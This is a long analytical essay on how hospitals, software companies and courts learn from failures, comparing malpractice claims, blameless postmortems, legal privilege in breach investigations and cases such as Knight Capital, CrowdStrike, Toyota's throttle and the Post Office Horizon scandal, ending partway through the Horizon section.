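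*Malpractice Claims and Incident Reporting* (Vetrugno, Foti and colleagues, 2022) measured how soon incident reports and malpractice claims followed an event at a large teaching hospital in Rome. Staff filed 99% of incident reports within a week, while claims arrived up to seven years later. Two claims concerned objects that surgeons had unknowingly left in patients' abdomens. Surgeons at other hospitals found the objects, and the Rome hospital learned of them three and five years after the original operations.

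Vetrugno and colleagues also used an insurance method to estimate how many incidents staff had yet to report, and found almost none. But the method predicts late reports from past delays, so it doesn't count incidents that staff never report. The objects left in patients show that staff never reported some incidents.

They also doubt that old claims can teach a hospital much, because it may have changed since the error. The objection is reasonable if the hospital has new procedures, but if its surgical teams still count sponges the same way, a five-year-old claim is a useful warning. Some claims also arrived quickly. In 2021 the hospital learned from claims, about four months late, of falls in its emergency department that staff hadn't reported, and it made improvements in response.

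### Harm that staff saw and did not record

The Rome hospital also received claims for bowels perforated during keyhole surgery, but no incident reports about them. The surgeons saw perforation as a known complication, so they didn't think it needed reporting.

American hospitals fail to record much of the harm that happens to their patients. For the 2025 report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) asked hospitals about harm that its own reviewers had found among Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the detailed figures. Hospitals answered questions about 266 events. They had failed to capture 49% of them in any reporting or monitoring system, and for another 16% the inspectors couldn't tell. That leaves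 94 events, or 35%, that hospitals had definitely captured.

In 46% of the missed cases, staff hadn't considered the event to be harm. In just under a fifth, the hospital didn't normally record that kind of event. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm. Of the 48 captured events with enough information to judge, hospitals had investigated 17 and changed something after 11. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals had to report 15 of the 94 events to outside authorities and reported five.

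In 2012 the HHS inspector general's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that hospitals' incident reporting captured only 14% of harm. The later figure also includes other kinds of monitoring, so the increase doesn't show that staff had become more willing to report. Medical record reviews flagged 54% of the 94 events and real-time monitoring flagged 40%, and neither method depends on anyone choosing to report.

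Fear of punishment doesn't explain much of this. A nurse who thinks a bowel perforation is a normal risk of surgery won't report it even if promised immunity. A lawsuit can help here because the patient's expert will ask whether a more careful surgeon would have avoided the injury. The hospital could ask the same question if it defined harm more broadly, as the inspector general recommended.

In other cases the doctors knew that something had gone wrong. For *Studying Medical Error in Situ* (2005), the legal scholar Lori Andrews studied how doctors in one hospital talked about errors and which ones they reported. As Schwartz recounts, senior doctors told new residents not to fill out incident reports. Nurses filed most of the reports, generally about mundane errors. Over two years, only 13.49% of the patients who brought claims had an incident report on file.

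The doctors discussed serious errors among themselves on ward rounds and in meetings. More than half of the patients affected by these errors never appeared in the incident reports or the risk managers' files. The hospital's administrators therefore learned things from lawsuits that its doctors already knew.

Listening to doctors can reveal far more serious events than legal claims do. In *An alternative strategy for studying adverse events in medical care*, trained observers attended rounds, shift changes and case conferences covering 1,047 patients. Without suing anyone or compelling anyone to talk, they learned that about 185 of the patients had experienced serious events that lengthened their stay. Only 13 patients made claims, though some of the events may not have involved negligence.

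Interviews with doctors can reveal errors that medical records leave out. Rosenthal, Cornett and Sutcliffe (2005), in *Beyond the medical record*, interviewed 26 residents about 73 cases that involved errors, and found that staff had formally noted fewer than half of the errors in the patient's record. Reviewers who read only the records will miss many of the unrecorded errors. A lawyer deciding whether to take a case may miss them too, but one who takes the case can question the doctor under oath.

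### What risk managers say they learn

Schwartz's study is the broadest on what hospitals learn from being sued. She interviewed 35 people, most of them responsible for risk or patient safety in hospitals, and surveyed a national association with over 5,000 members, of whom 413 responded. About 58% said that more than a tenth of the claims and lawsuits against their hospital concerned alleged negligence they hadn't known about.

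Large hospitals learned more in this way than small ones. Almost 60% of respondents from hospitals with over 400 beds gave that answer, compared with 35% from hospitals with fewer than 100. In a small hospital, the risk manager is more likely to hear about a bad case in conversation. Lawsuits may therefore partly make up for poor communication inside large hospitals, which fits what Andrews saw.

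Hospitals also used the evidence that lawyers gathered. In the survey, 81% said they often or sometimes reviewed material from discovery for safety lessons, and 72% said it often or sometimes revealed something new and useful. From depositions, one risk manager had learned of equipment failures and of an employee who had known about a problem without telling a superior. Another said lawyers examined cases more thoroughly than the hospital did in its own root cause analysis, the formal investigation that American hospitals must carry out after serious unexpected injuries.

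Hospitals learned some lessons only by looking at several claims together. One hospital noticed a cluster of claims about pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). It changed its computer system so that staff had to assess patients for clots, and its risk manager said that embolisms and related claims fell sharply. Another found a group of lawsuits over prostate cancer. Its doctors had made the right diagnoses, but patients weren't consistently following up, so the hospital set up a system to make sure they received treatment.

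Because so few people replied, the percentages may not represent hospitals in general. People who think lawsuits damage safety may have been less inclined to answer. Hospitals with over 400 beds supplied 41% of the responses but are only 9% of registered American hospitals. The respondents were also describing their own work, and risk managers have some reason to say that studying lawsuits is worthwhile. According to a review of the study on Jotwell, where law professors discuss new scholarship, Schwartz measured whether staff found lawsuits useful, not whether patients became safer.

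Other answers were less favourable to lawsuits. Respondents rated incident reports, reports to risk managers and patient complaints as more useful than any information from litigation. The other 42% said they learned something new from at most a tenth of claims, and one interviewee couldn't remember learning anything new from a lawsuit in 13 years. The study makes a good case that lawsuits reveal some errors that hospitals would otherwise miss, but it can't show how many.

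Patients can sometimes provide the same information without suing. *Getting the whole story* matched five years of complaints and incident reports at a large London hospital and found 446 incidents that appeared in both. The patients' accounts mentioned 582 related safety problems that staff had missed. In 46% of the matched cases, patients and staff disagreed about why the problem occurred. A complaint gives the hospital the patient's account much sooner than a lawsuit does, but it doesn't let the patient demand documents if the hospital rejects it.

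### Silence while a case is open

Schwartz's interviews also contain some of the better evidence that lawsuits suppress discussion. A few risk managers avoided discussing open cases in detail because the patient's lawyer might be able to obtain a record of what they said. One said her hospital used to share important safety information from lawsuits only with people who needed to know. If it changed a policy as a result, she said, "we would not broadcast why we were making that change".

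Her hospital later became a patient safety organisation, a status under a 2005 federal law that protects safety discussions from legal discovery. She said staff could then discuss problems as they arose, without waiting for the case to close. A manager at another hospital that had just gained the status expected the same. At a third hospital, managers asked employees to put additional comments about an incident on a separate sheet that lawyers couldn't obtain.

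These accounts come from a handful of people, but they are more convincing than doctors' general statements about fearing lawsuits because they describe specific changes in what hospitals did. They show that the threat of legal discovery can delay learning and limit who takes part. They also suggest a remedy that preserves the patient's right to sue, since the privilege covers the hospital's discussion of an error but not the underlying medical records.

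The same privilege may do less to make doctors report errors. A 2003 survey of the 50 states, which Schwartz cites, found about as much underreporting where the law kept reports confidential as where it didn't. In her own survey, 84% of hospitals in states that protect apologies had a policy of apologising for substandard care, compared with 80% in other states. Only 35 hospitals were in those other states, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

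### Reading closed claims

Researchers can also combine claims from many hospitals to find patterns that a single hospital would miss because the errors are too rare. According to CRICO's *Funding and Participants*, claim files include the hospital's internal investigations, whereas an incident report may be only a few sentences long.

Reviewers in *Medical Errors Involving Trainees* (Singh, 2007) first decided whether the patient had a bad outcome and how severe it was. They then considered 17 factors that might have contributed, and only then judged whether an error caused the outcome. One reviewer handled each file and took 1.6 hours on average. In a similar study, the people training the reviewers stressed that an error was not the same as legal negligence, and that whether the insurer had paid depended on more than the merits of the case.

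The reviewers still know that the patient was injured, so hindsight can bias them just as it can bias an expert witness. A second reviewer could show how much judgments vary but wouldn't remove that bias.

CRICO insures the hospitals affiliated with Harvard. By the time of Schwartz's interviews, it had sorted thirty years of claims against them into a single set of categories and had begun doing the same for other hospitals. One interviewee said its database held 30% of all American malpractice cases. Hospitals can use the database to compare their claims with those of similar hospitals and find areas to investigate. The comparison alone can't explain a difference, because a hospital with many claims for late diagnosis may be diagnosing badly or may have patients who are more likely to sue.

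### Did closed claims make anaesthesia safer?

People who argue that lawsuits improve safety nearly always mention anaesthesia. In 1983 the American Society of Anesthesiologists, whose members were facing many malpractice claims, began studying closed claims. In the first 900 files, researchers found 14 patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped. Such cases were so rare that anaesthetists hadn't previously been particularly concerned about them.

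According to Schwartz, the rate of anaesthesia errors fell from between one in 10,000 and one in 20,000 to one in 200,000 over about ten years. Other writers usually give these figures for deaths. She adds that the closed claims study "is considered the main cause" of the improvement.

The evidence for that is thin. She cites a review article and a letter to a medical journal that relied on a British source for the fall itself, and articles by legal scholars for its cause. None of these sources compares anaesthetists who had the study's findings with those who didn't, and anaesthesia was changing in other ways. For example, devices that continuously measure blood oxygen became common in operating theatres during the 1980s.

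The dates also count against the strongest version of the claim. The society adopted national standards for monitoring patients in 1986, two years before the study's finding about sudden cardiac arrest came out, so the finding can't have prompted them. Results published after 1986 may still have shown where the standards fell short or persuaded anaesthetists to follow them.

Lawsuits may also have helped by giving anaesthetists a financial reason to look for improvements. The review on Jotwell says that high insurance premiums helped prompt their concerted effort on safety. Much of the knowledge they used may have come from sources other than lawsuits. The closed claims study did identify a danger that individual hospitals had missed, but nobody has shown how many lives that saved.

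### Which injuries become claims

Closed claims are a skewed sample of medical errors, partly because about a third of them don't involve an error. According to Schwartz, Studdert and colleagues (2006) reached that estimate by having doctors review more than 1,400 closed claims. Few of the claims without an error were made up, since nearly all the patients had a documented injury, and almost half of these claims were close calls or had some supporting evidence.

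The outcome matched the reviewers' judgment in 73% of cases. Most of the mismatches were errors that went unpaid, rather than payments made without an error. A researcher who counted only paid claims would therefore miss some real errors and include some cases without one, which is a good reason to have reviewers judge every file for themselves.

The errors that never lead to a claim are a bigger problem. Severe injuries are more likely to lead to lawsuits, so they are overrepresented in claims. Suppose negligence causes 1,000 injuries, 100 of them severe, and 15% of severely injured patients sue but only 1% of the others do. That gives 15 claims for severe injuries and nine for less severe ones, so severe injuries make up 10% of the injuries but more than 60% of the claims. Caps on damages skew the sample further, leaving patients with no wages to lose underrepresented.

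A skewed sample can still show that a particular failure is possible. The 14 cardiac arrests were real, even if the other 886 files were unrepresentative. But researchers can't tell from claims alone how often a failure happens or whether it is becoming more common.

Claims also make it hard to identify causes, because the files contain only cases that ended badly. Finding that staff were tired in 40% of them means little without knowing how often staff were equally tired when nothing went wrong. In a 2003 study of sponges and instruments left inside patients, Gawande and colleagues used claims to find the cases, then compared them with patients who had the same kinds of operation without the mistake. The mistake was much more likely in emergency operations and when surgeons had to change their plan partway through. A database of closed claims about AI would need a similar comparison between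 logs from the failures and logs from ordinary use.

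## Software postmortems and the effect of lawyers on them

Software companies log ordinary use as well as failures, and customers rarely sue over an outage. Engineers have therefore been able to investigate many of their own failures and write postmortems without much interference from lawyers. Companies worry more about being sued after a cyberattack, so lawyers often run those investigations. We can therefore roughly compare what people write down with and without a lawyer in charge.

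### How engineers write a postmortem

Google's engineers decide in advance which events need a postmortem. According to *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large systems, common triggers are any loss of data, an outage that users notice, and a failure that the monitoring system missed.

The people involved then build a timeline together, as Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* describes. Each engineer explains what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected and assumed. A log might show that someone deleted a database at 14:05, but not that they thought they were working on a test copy.

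The group uses the timeline to work out which conditions contributed to the failure, then agrees on action items, such as making the live database look different from the test copy. At Google, senior engineers check whether the draft explains the cause in enough depth and gives the repairs the right priority. The team then shares the postmortem as widely within the company as is useful. New staff sometimes use these documents to re-enact old failures.

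John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, explained the reasoning in a 2012 essay that he later reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Engineers who expect punishment leave out details. Managers then know less about how people really do the work, hidden weaknesses stay in place, and the next failure leads to more punishment. Allspaw assumes that an engineer's actions made sense to them at the time, so the useful question is why. He denies that this excuses engineers from responsibility, because they still have to give a full account and help prevent a repeat.

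Google goes further and has postmortem writers assume that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. This assumption makes it easier for people to speak, but an investigation might need to find out whether it is true. If a manager ignored three warnings to save money, a writer following Google's rule would have trouble saying so.

### Three faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, complained that its answers had got worse. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, shows how the diagnosis changed. On 9 September Anthropic announced that it had fixed two bugs and was still investigating complaints about another version of the model. The postmortem it published on 17 September described three bugs.

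InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the three bugs. One sent requests to servers set up for a different length of text. It affected a small share of requests when it began on 5 August, and 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 version in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another was a wrong setting on some servers, which corrupted the output of three versions, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The last was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. It sometimes made the model skip the most likely next word, and it affected the Haiku 3.5 version for almost two weeks.

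The bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different chips, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic admitted that its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong. Anthropic said detailed reports from users had helped it find the bugs, and promised more sensitive tests and better tools for investigating complaints.

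A lawsuit would have been a poor way to find the compiler bug, because no customer could see it from outside and few had lost enough to pay for an expert who could. Anthropic's decision to publish the details also let outsiders judge the repair. InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who pointed out that Anthropic's published test for the bug only printed its results and wasn't a proper automated test.

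Outsiders can't check everything in the postmortem, though. Some users had suspected Anthropic of lowering quality to cope with heavy demand, and Anthropic said it never does this. A plaintiff could have demanded the server settings and internal messages that would confirm or refute this, but readers have to trust the company. Anthropic could also be frank at little legal risk, since a few weeks of worse answers are hard to turn into a claim for damages. A company risks more by being as frank about a failure that hurt someone, and this problem also affects OpenAI's reports on its failures.

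### What companies don't publish

The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which the researcher Courtney Nash launched in 2021, collects public reports of software failures. It has about 10,000 entries, ranging from full postmortems to news stories and status updates of a few lines. Many say that a service failed and recovered without explaining why, and hardly any describe near misses.

Companies choose what to publish, so the database can't show how common any kind of failure is. Public postmortems probably overrepresent failures that customers had already noticed. An organisation that denies having a fault, as Britain's Post Office did for years with its Horizon accounting software, won't publish a postmortem about it. Closed malpractice claims can't show how common failures are either, but they overrepresent severe injuries.

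### Does the blame go away?

Critics of blameless postmortems argue that people still blame each other but stop saying so. Google's advice gives this some support. Google concedes that a postmortem clearly identifies the actions that led to the failure, so colleagues can often work out who took them. It also warns against stigmatising people who produce a lot of postmortems, which suggests that some colleagues notice how many each person produces.

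A former Etsy facilitator who had worked on about 50 postmortems wrote in LeadDev that colleagues readily gave up retribution, but humiliation was harder to remove because people blamed themselves. J. Paul Reed, another engineer, argued in 2016 that people blame by instinct, and that teams should be "blame-aware", admitting the instinct so they can correct for it. Unspoken blame may also be less fair than open criticism, because the engineer has no chance to respond to it.

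Defenders of blameless processes reply that such a process only has to control what the company does, not how people feel. Allspaw expected hindsight to keep distorting people's judgments. An engineer who is embarrassed but sure of keeping their job can still explain what happened. This reply is reasonable if managers keep their promise when they decide on pay and promotion.

Google offers one story as evidence. An engineer released a change that took down a critical service, reversed it within four minutes, and received two bonuses from colleagues and applause from thousands of staff, including the company's founders. But the engineer had handled the failure very well, so the treatment of someone who took four hours would be better evidence.

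There is very little controlled evidence that blamelessness improves learning. No published experiment seems to have assigned some software teams to blameless reviews and others to ordinary ones, then counted later failures. Google says it has fewer outages thanks to its postmortem culture but gives no figures, and a later version of the chapter cites Google's "experience" to support the claim that blamelessness makes systems more reliable.

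The nearest good evidence is about debriefs in general. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples and found that people who held debriefs performed about 25% better than those who didn't. They studied debriefs meant for learning, so the result supports discussing what happened but can't show how much worse a discussion aimed at assigning blame would have been.

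### When lawyers run the investigation

The main evidence that liability damages investigations comes from Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods's *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). Between 2020 and 2022, they held 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks.

A company that suffers a breach often calls a lawyer first, sometimes because its insurer's hotline goes straight to a law firm. The lawyer then hires the technical investigators. Privilege can cover their work if they did it to help the lawyer give legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit, but not if the company would have wanted the same work for business reasons. Companies therefore have a legal incentive to make an investigation look less like an attempt to fix the problem.

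A ruling in 2020 made lawyers more cautious. After the bank Capital One lost the data of 100 million customers, its law firm directed the security company Mandiant to investigate. Mandiant wrote a report with a timeline, an analysis of which defences had failed and a list of repairs. The court ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers who were suing, because the bank hadn't shown that the report would have been much different without the threat of litigation. The court also noted that the bank had shared the report with technical staff and managers.

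The customers obtained a thorough explanation of that breach, but lawyers responded by having fewer such reports written about later breaches. All 23 lawyers in the study said they didn't always encourage a written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One said that about 75% of cases had produced a report before the ruling and at most 25% now did. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to record "all the screw ups".

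When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it closely. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several wanted no written recommendations, because if a company carried out only three of nine and was then breached again, plaintiffs could point to the other six. Many also preferred investigators who had never worked for the company. This helps to establish privilege, but the investigators then have to learn the company's network during the emergency.

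Some lawyers thought spoken advice was enough. Investigators disagreed, and one pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block. Without a written report, staff who want money for better security also have nothing to show their managers, and nobody can check a year later whether the company made the repairs. Several lawyers said they were least likely to ask for a report when the company's security had been very poor, so the worst failures may be the least documented.

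The study is good evidence of these practices and how they work. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't show how common a practice is or prove what causes it. They didn't interview companies' own general counsel or compare the later security of companies that received reports with that of companies that didn't.

Their findings also complicate the claim that liability is the cause. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and the law firms most committed to secrecy mainly handled smaller breaches, which were less likely to lead to expensive lawsuits. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that these firms may stress privilege partly because it keeps them in charge. Companies also kept testing their defences before any breach, although courts rarely protect those tests from discovery. Lawyers sometimes toned down the results, but most interviewees thought the benefits of testing far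 outweighed the legal risk.

Later legal advice is consistent with the interviews. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes a more recent case in which a court refused to protect the report on a ransomware attack at the company McMenamins. According to guidance on the legal site JD Supra, reports full of technical findings and recommended repairs are harder to protect because they look like business documents.

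### Protecting the analysis and disclosing the facts

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege for the response to a breach, whoever carries it out. It would cover engineers' internal discussions as well as outside reports, and a company wouldn't lose it by sharing a report with its insurer or regulator. Tests done before a breach would stay open to discovery. They also suggest barring plaintiffs from using later repairs as evidence of earlier negligence, as American courts already do with physical repairs.

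In exchange, companies would have to disclose standard facts about every severe breach. A more ambitious version would use automatic tools to preserve server logs and copies of disks for plaintiffs and regulators, so that the company couldn't decide which evidence survived. Plaintiffs would lose the expert's explanation, but another expert could produce one from the same evidence. That would cost them more, and some would give up.

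Staff at one hospital began to discuss open cases after it gained a similar privilege, which gives some reason to expect the proposal to work. But hospitals in states that kept reports confidential had about as much underreporting as hospitals elsewhere. The proposal may therefore do more to get investigators to write down what they find than to get employees to admit mistakes.

### The same advice reaches AI companies

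Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, that AI companies and their insurers may likewise prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and may bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. They base this prediction on evidence from cyber insurance and offer no new observations of AI companies.

The report proposes that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. An insurer about to pay has more influence over a company than a researcher asking for voluntary cooperation. The report also argues that governments should make companies disclose severe incidents, because no voluntary system is likely to get developers to share near misses that could damage their reputations. Several of the report's contributors, including its lead author, work for companies that sell insurance,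 so they would gain from better data, but the proposal would also make their industry less secretive.

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms caused by AI. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he similarly writes that the companies best placed to explain AI failures are also the most reluctant to document them, because plaintiffs could obtain the records. Many instead collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents.

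McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could lead to repairs that would otherwise never be made. But it also resembles the arrangement that worried Schwarcz's investigators, who compared advice that reached engineers through lawyers to a game of telephone. An engineer might be told to limit what an agent can spend without learning which failure prompted the instruction or whether the limit would have prevented that failure.

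### What regulators told engineers about Knight Capital

Fault-finding has also produced one of the most detailed public accounts of a failed software release. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million after its trading system sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and in 2013 it announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the SEC's findings.

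According to Feldman's case brief, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight was installing new code on eight servers when a technician missed one, and nobody checked. The missed server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had since moved the feature that signaled to this function that an order was complete, and had never retested the function. The new release reused the switch that had turned the old function on, so the missed server ran the old function and kept sending orders that the market had already filled.

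Before trading began, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to malfunction too. The order also describes an earlier failure, in October 2011, when Knight traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

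Few companies would volunteer that last finding. The SEC could demand records, and it had reason to look beyond the technician because the rule it was enforcing requires brokers to have adequate controls. The legal question was therefore about the organisation, much like the question in a good postmortem. The law firm WilmerHale passed the lessons on to other brokers in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, which advised them to consider whether their own controls were adequate.

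Allspaw objected at the time that engineers shouldn't mistake the order for a postmortem. The order lists many things Knight failed to do, but includes little about why the firm's staff thought their actions were reasonable. For example, it records that nobody acted on the emails, but not how many similar emails the recipients got on a normal morning. It also took more than 14 months to appear, while Anthropic published its postmortem within weeks.

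### CrowdStrike explains itself and Delta sues

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company published a root cause analysis less than three weeks later, when lawsuits were already likely. The update required CrowdStrike's software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st, so tests hadn't exposed the mismatch. When the software tried to read the missing item, it read memory outside the permitted area and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had sent the update to customers all at once, and it promised to release such updates in stages.

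The threat of litigation evidently didn't stop CrowdStrike from giving a precise technical explanation. The company had little chance of hiding the fault, since outside engineers could examine the file on their own crashed machines. Its customers also wanted an explanation before they would trust another update.

Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, sued CrowdStrike in October 2024 and put its losses at more than $500 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead, including a claim of gross negligence. She noted in her ruling that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong". Lawyers at other companies could easily take that as a reason to tell executives to say less.

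The lawsuit could also reveal details that the analysis largely omits, such as why CrowdStrike hadn't released these updates in stages before and whether any employee had objected. Delta would have to answer questions too, including about its slow recovery, which CrowdStrike blames on the airline's outdated systems but which a supplier can't investigate in its own postmortem. If the two companies settle, though, the public may never see the answers.

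### A safety board that lasted three years

The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to try to bring aviation-style safety investigations to cybersecurity. Its members came from federal agencies and private companies. The board could not punish anyone or compel evidence, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

The board's most useful report, published in 2024, dealt with hackers linked to China who had used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email. In its own postmortem, published in September 2023, Microsoft said the key had probably leaked through a file saved when a system crashed. The board found that Microsoft had no evidence of this. Microsoft admitted to the board in November that the postmortem was inaccurate, but didn't correct it until March 2024. The board couldn't fine anyone, but it got the correction by asking repeatedly whether Microsoft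 would make one. In its report, the board did blame Microsoft, calling the intrusion preventable and the company's security culture inadequate.

The board was weaker than the NTSB in other ways. Some of its members worked for companies that competed with those under review. The executive order that created it told it to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers entered government networks through a software update, but it never did that review. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members in January 2025, while they were investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. The new administration could end the board's work without a vote in Congress because the board existed only by executive order, whereas the NTSB exists by act of Congress.

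## Six failures examined both with and without blame

The Cyber Safety Review Board could keep asking Microsoft questions, but it couldn't search the company's files. Lawyers, prosecutors and congressional committees can demand records, and they sometimes examine a failure that others have studied without trying to assign fault, as happened with six failures involving software. The comparison is uneven because NASA engineers or official crash investigators examined some of these failures, while in Idaho the only earlier check was the state's own appeals process.

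### Toyota's electronic throttle

With the 2002 Camry, Toyota began replacing the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the engine with sensors, a motor and software. Some drivers complained that their cars sped up by themselves. Some of these events happened because a floor mat trapped the pedal or the pedal itself stuck. In March 2010 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, brought in NASA to find out whether the electronics could have caused others.

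NASA's engineers had unrestricted access to the throttle's design and source code, and they studied six cars that NHTSA had bought from owners who had complained. According to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), they examined more than 280,000 lines of code and exposed the cars to strong electromagnetic interference. In one faulty pedal they found a tin whisker, a tiny metal growth that had caused a partial short circuit. After ten months they concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the throttle opening wide. They could imagine a software malfunction that opened it without the car's monitoring chip detecting the fault, and they warned that a lack of proof didn't mean such a malfunction couldn't happen.

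Ray LaHood, the US transportation secretary, left out that warning. IEEE Spectrum quotes him as saying there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas". The study still had practical effects. The US Department of Transportation (2011) said NHTSA was considering rules requiring a brake that overrides the accelerator, and a data recorder in every passenger vehicle.

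Meanwhile, people who had crashed were suing Toyota. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had crashed in Oklahoma in September 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Lawyers for several groups of plaintiffs hired Michael Barr, a specialist in the software that controls machines. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) says he led seven engineers who began reviewing the code in January 2012. They worked under confidentiality agreements in a secure room in Maryland and had access to the code for about 18 months.

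Barr's slides for the Bookout trial, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, list several things that NASA had wrong. Toyota had told NASA that the main processor's memory could detect and correct errors, but it couldn't. NASA's report counts error correction among the system's protections, which supports Barr's account of what NASA believed. Toyota had also said that the software used 41% of a critical area of working memory, but Barr calculated 94%. NASA never received the monitoring chip's code, which a supplier had written, and a Toyota engineer admitted under oath that Toyota hadn't received it either.

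Barr argued that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop a program he called Task X, which read the accelerator pedal and also ran most of the safety checks. When testers deliberately stopped it in a moving car, the throttle stuck and the car accelerated for about 30 seconds, past the cruise control's setting of 68 mph to more than 90 mph.

In October 2013 the jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

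The cause of Bookout's crash is still disputed. Barr told the court he couldn't identify the specific defect with complete certainty, partly because restarting the car erases the evidence. In 2016 NHTSA rejected a petition based on the software theories. The Federal Register's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2016) says the experts had not identified a precise cause or reproduced the alleged defects in testing. It also quotes plaintiffs' lawyers in a related case, who conceded in 2013 that they had been unable to reproduce unintended acceleration under driving conditions. Barr's test doesn't contradict this, because his testers stopped Task X themselves and nobody showed the software stopping it in ordinary driving.

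Other engineers object that the theory needs an unlikely sequence of events. If Task X had stopped and Bookout had then pressed the brake, or fully released it, a check on the monitoring chip should have cut the throttle to idle within a fraction of a second. For the throttle to stay open, she would need to have been braking already when the task stopped and never fully released the pedal. Barr replied that many people who pump the brake don't fully release it. Koopman (2014), the plaintiffs' other software expert, pointed to 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that she had braked against an open throttle. The argument continued four years after the verdict, when Chapman (2017), in *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case*, circulated a critique by the engineer David Cummings and Koopman's rebuttal.

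The lawsuit therefore produced a more accurate account of the software than NASA's, but it did not establish that the software caused this crash. NHTSA could have asked Barr to demonstrate his findings, but he says nobody from its defects office contacted him, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition*, which is sharply critical of the agency.

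In an earlier prosecution, Koua Fong Lee said that the brakes on his Camry had failed before it hit another car in Minnesota, killing three people. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he spent two and a half years in prison. According to Safety Research & Strategies, a judge ordered a new trial in 2010 after the Toyota complaints had raised doubts about driver error, and the prosecutor dropped the charges. Lee's 1996 Camry did not have the electronic throttle, so his case is not evidence for Barr's theory.

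### Horizon's error logs

From 1999, Britain's Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, had to make up any losses they were responsible for. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from them, and it prosecuted hundreds for theft or false accounting. These prosecutions were a fault-finding process, and they repeatedly blamed people for shortfalls that the software could have caused. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

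The Post Office spent years assuring courts, politicians and its own subpostmasters that Horizon was reliable. Under pressure from members of parliament, it hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012 to review the system. In their 2013 interim report, they described two bugs but said they had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. They had no power to compel anyone to cooperate, and they later complained that the Post Office was withholding files they needed. The Post Office ended their work in 2015.

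Alan Bates and 554 others gained that power when they sued. In disclosure, the English version of discovery, they obtained Fujitsu's known error log, in which support staff recorded faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office at first resisted handing it over. Each side had its own IT expert, according to the judgment of the High Court of Justice (2019), and the claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, used the logs to trace bugs to the branches they had affected.

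The judge listed these bugs by year in the High Court of Justice's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019). One of them, the receipts and payments mismatch, could make a shortfall disappear from a branch's screen while it remained in the central accounts. Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed this bug at a meeting in 2010 and warned in their notes that if it became widely known, it might affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. Liability gave them a reason to keep quiet about the bug, and the details came out only through another lawsuit.

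Cross-examination added to the evidence from the logs. The Post Office called Torstein Godeseth, Fujitsu's chief architect for the system, as its own witness. Computer Weekly reports that his evidence was so damaging to the Post Office that its lawyers ended up attacking his accuracy. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, described how staff could change branch accounts remotely.

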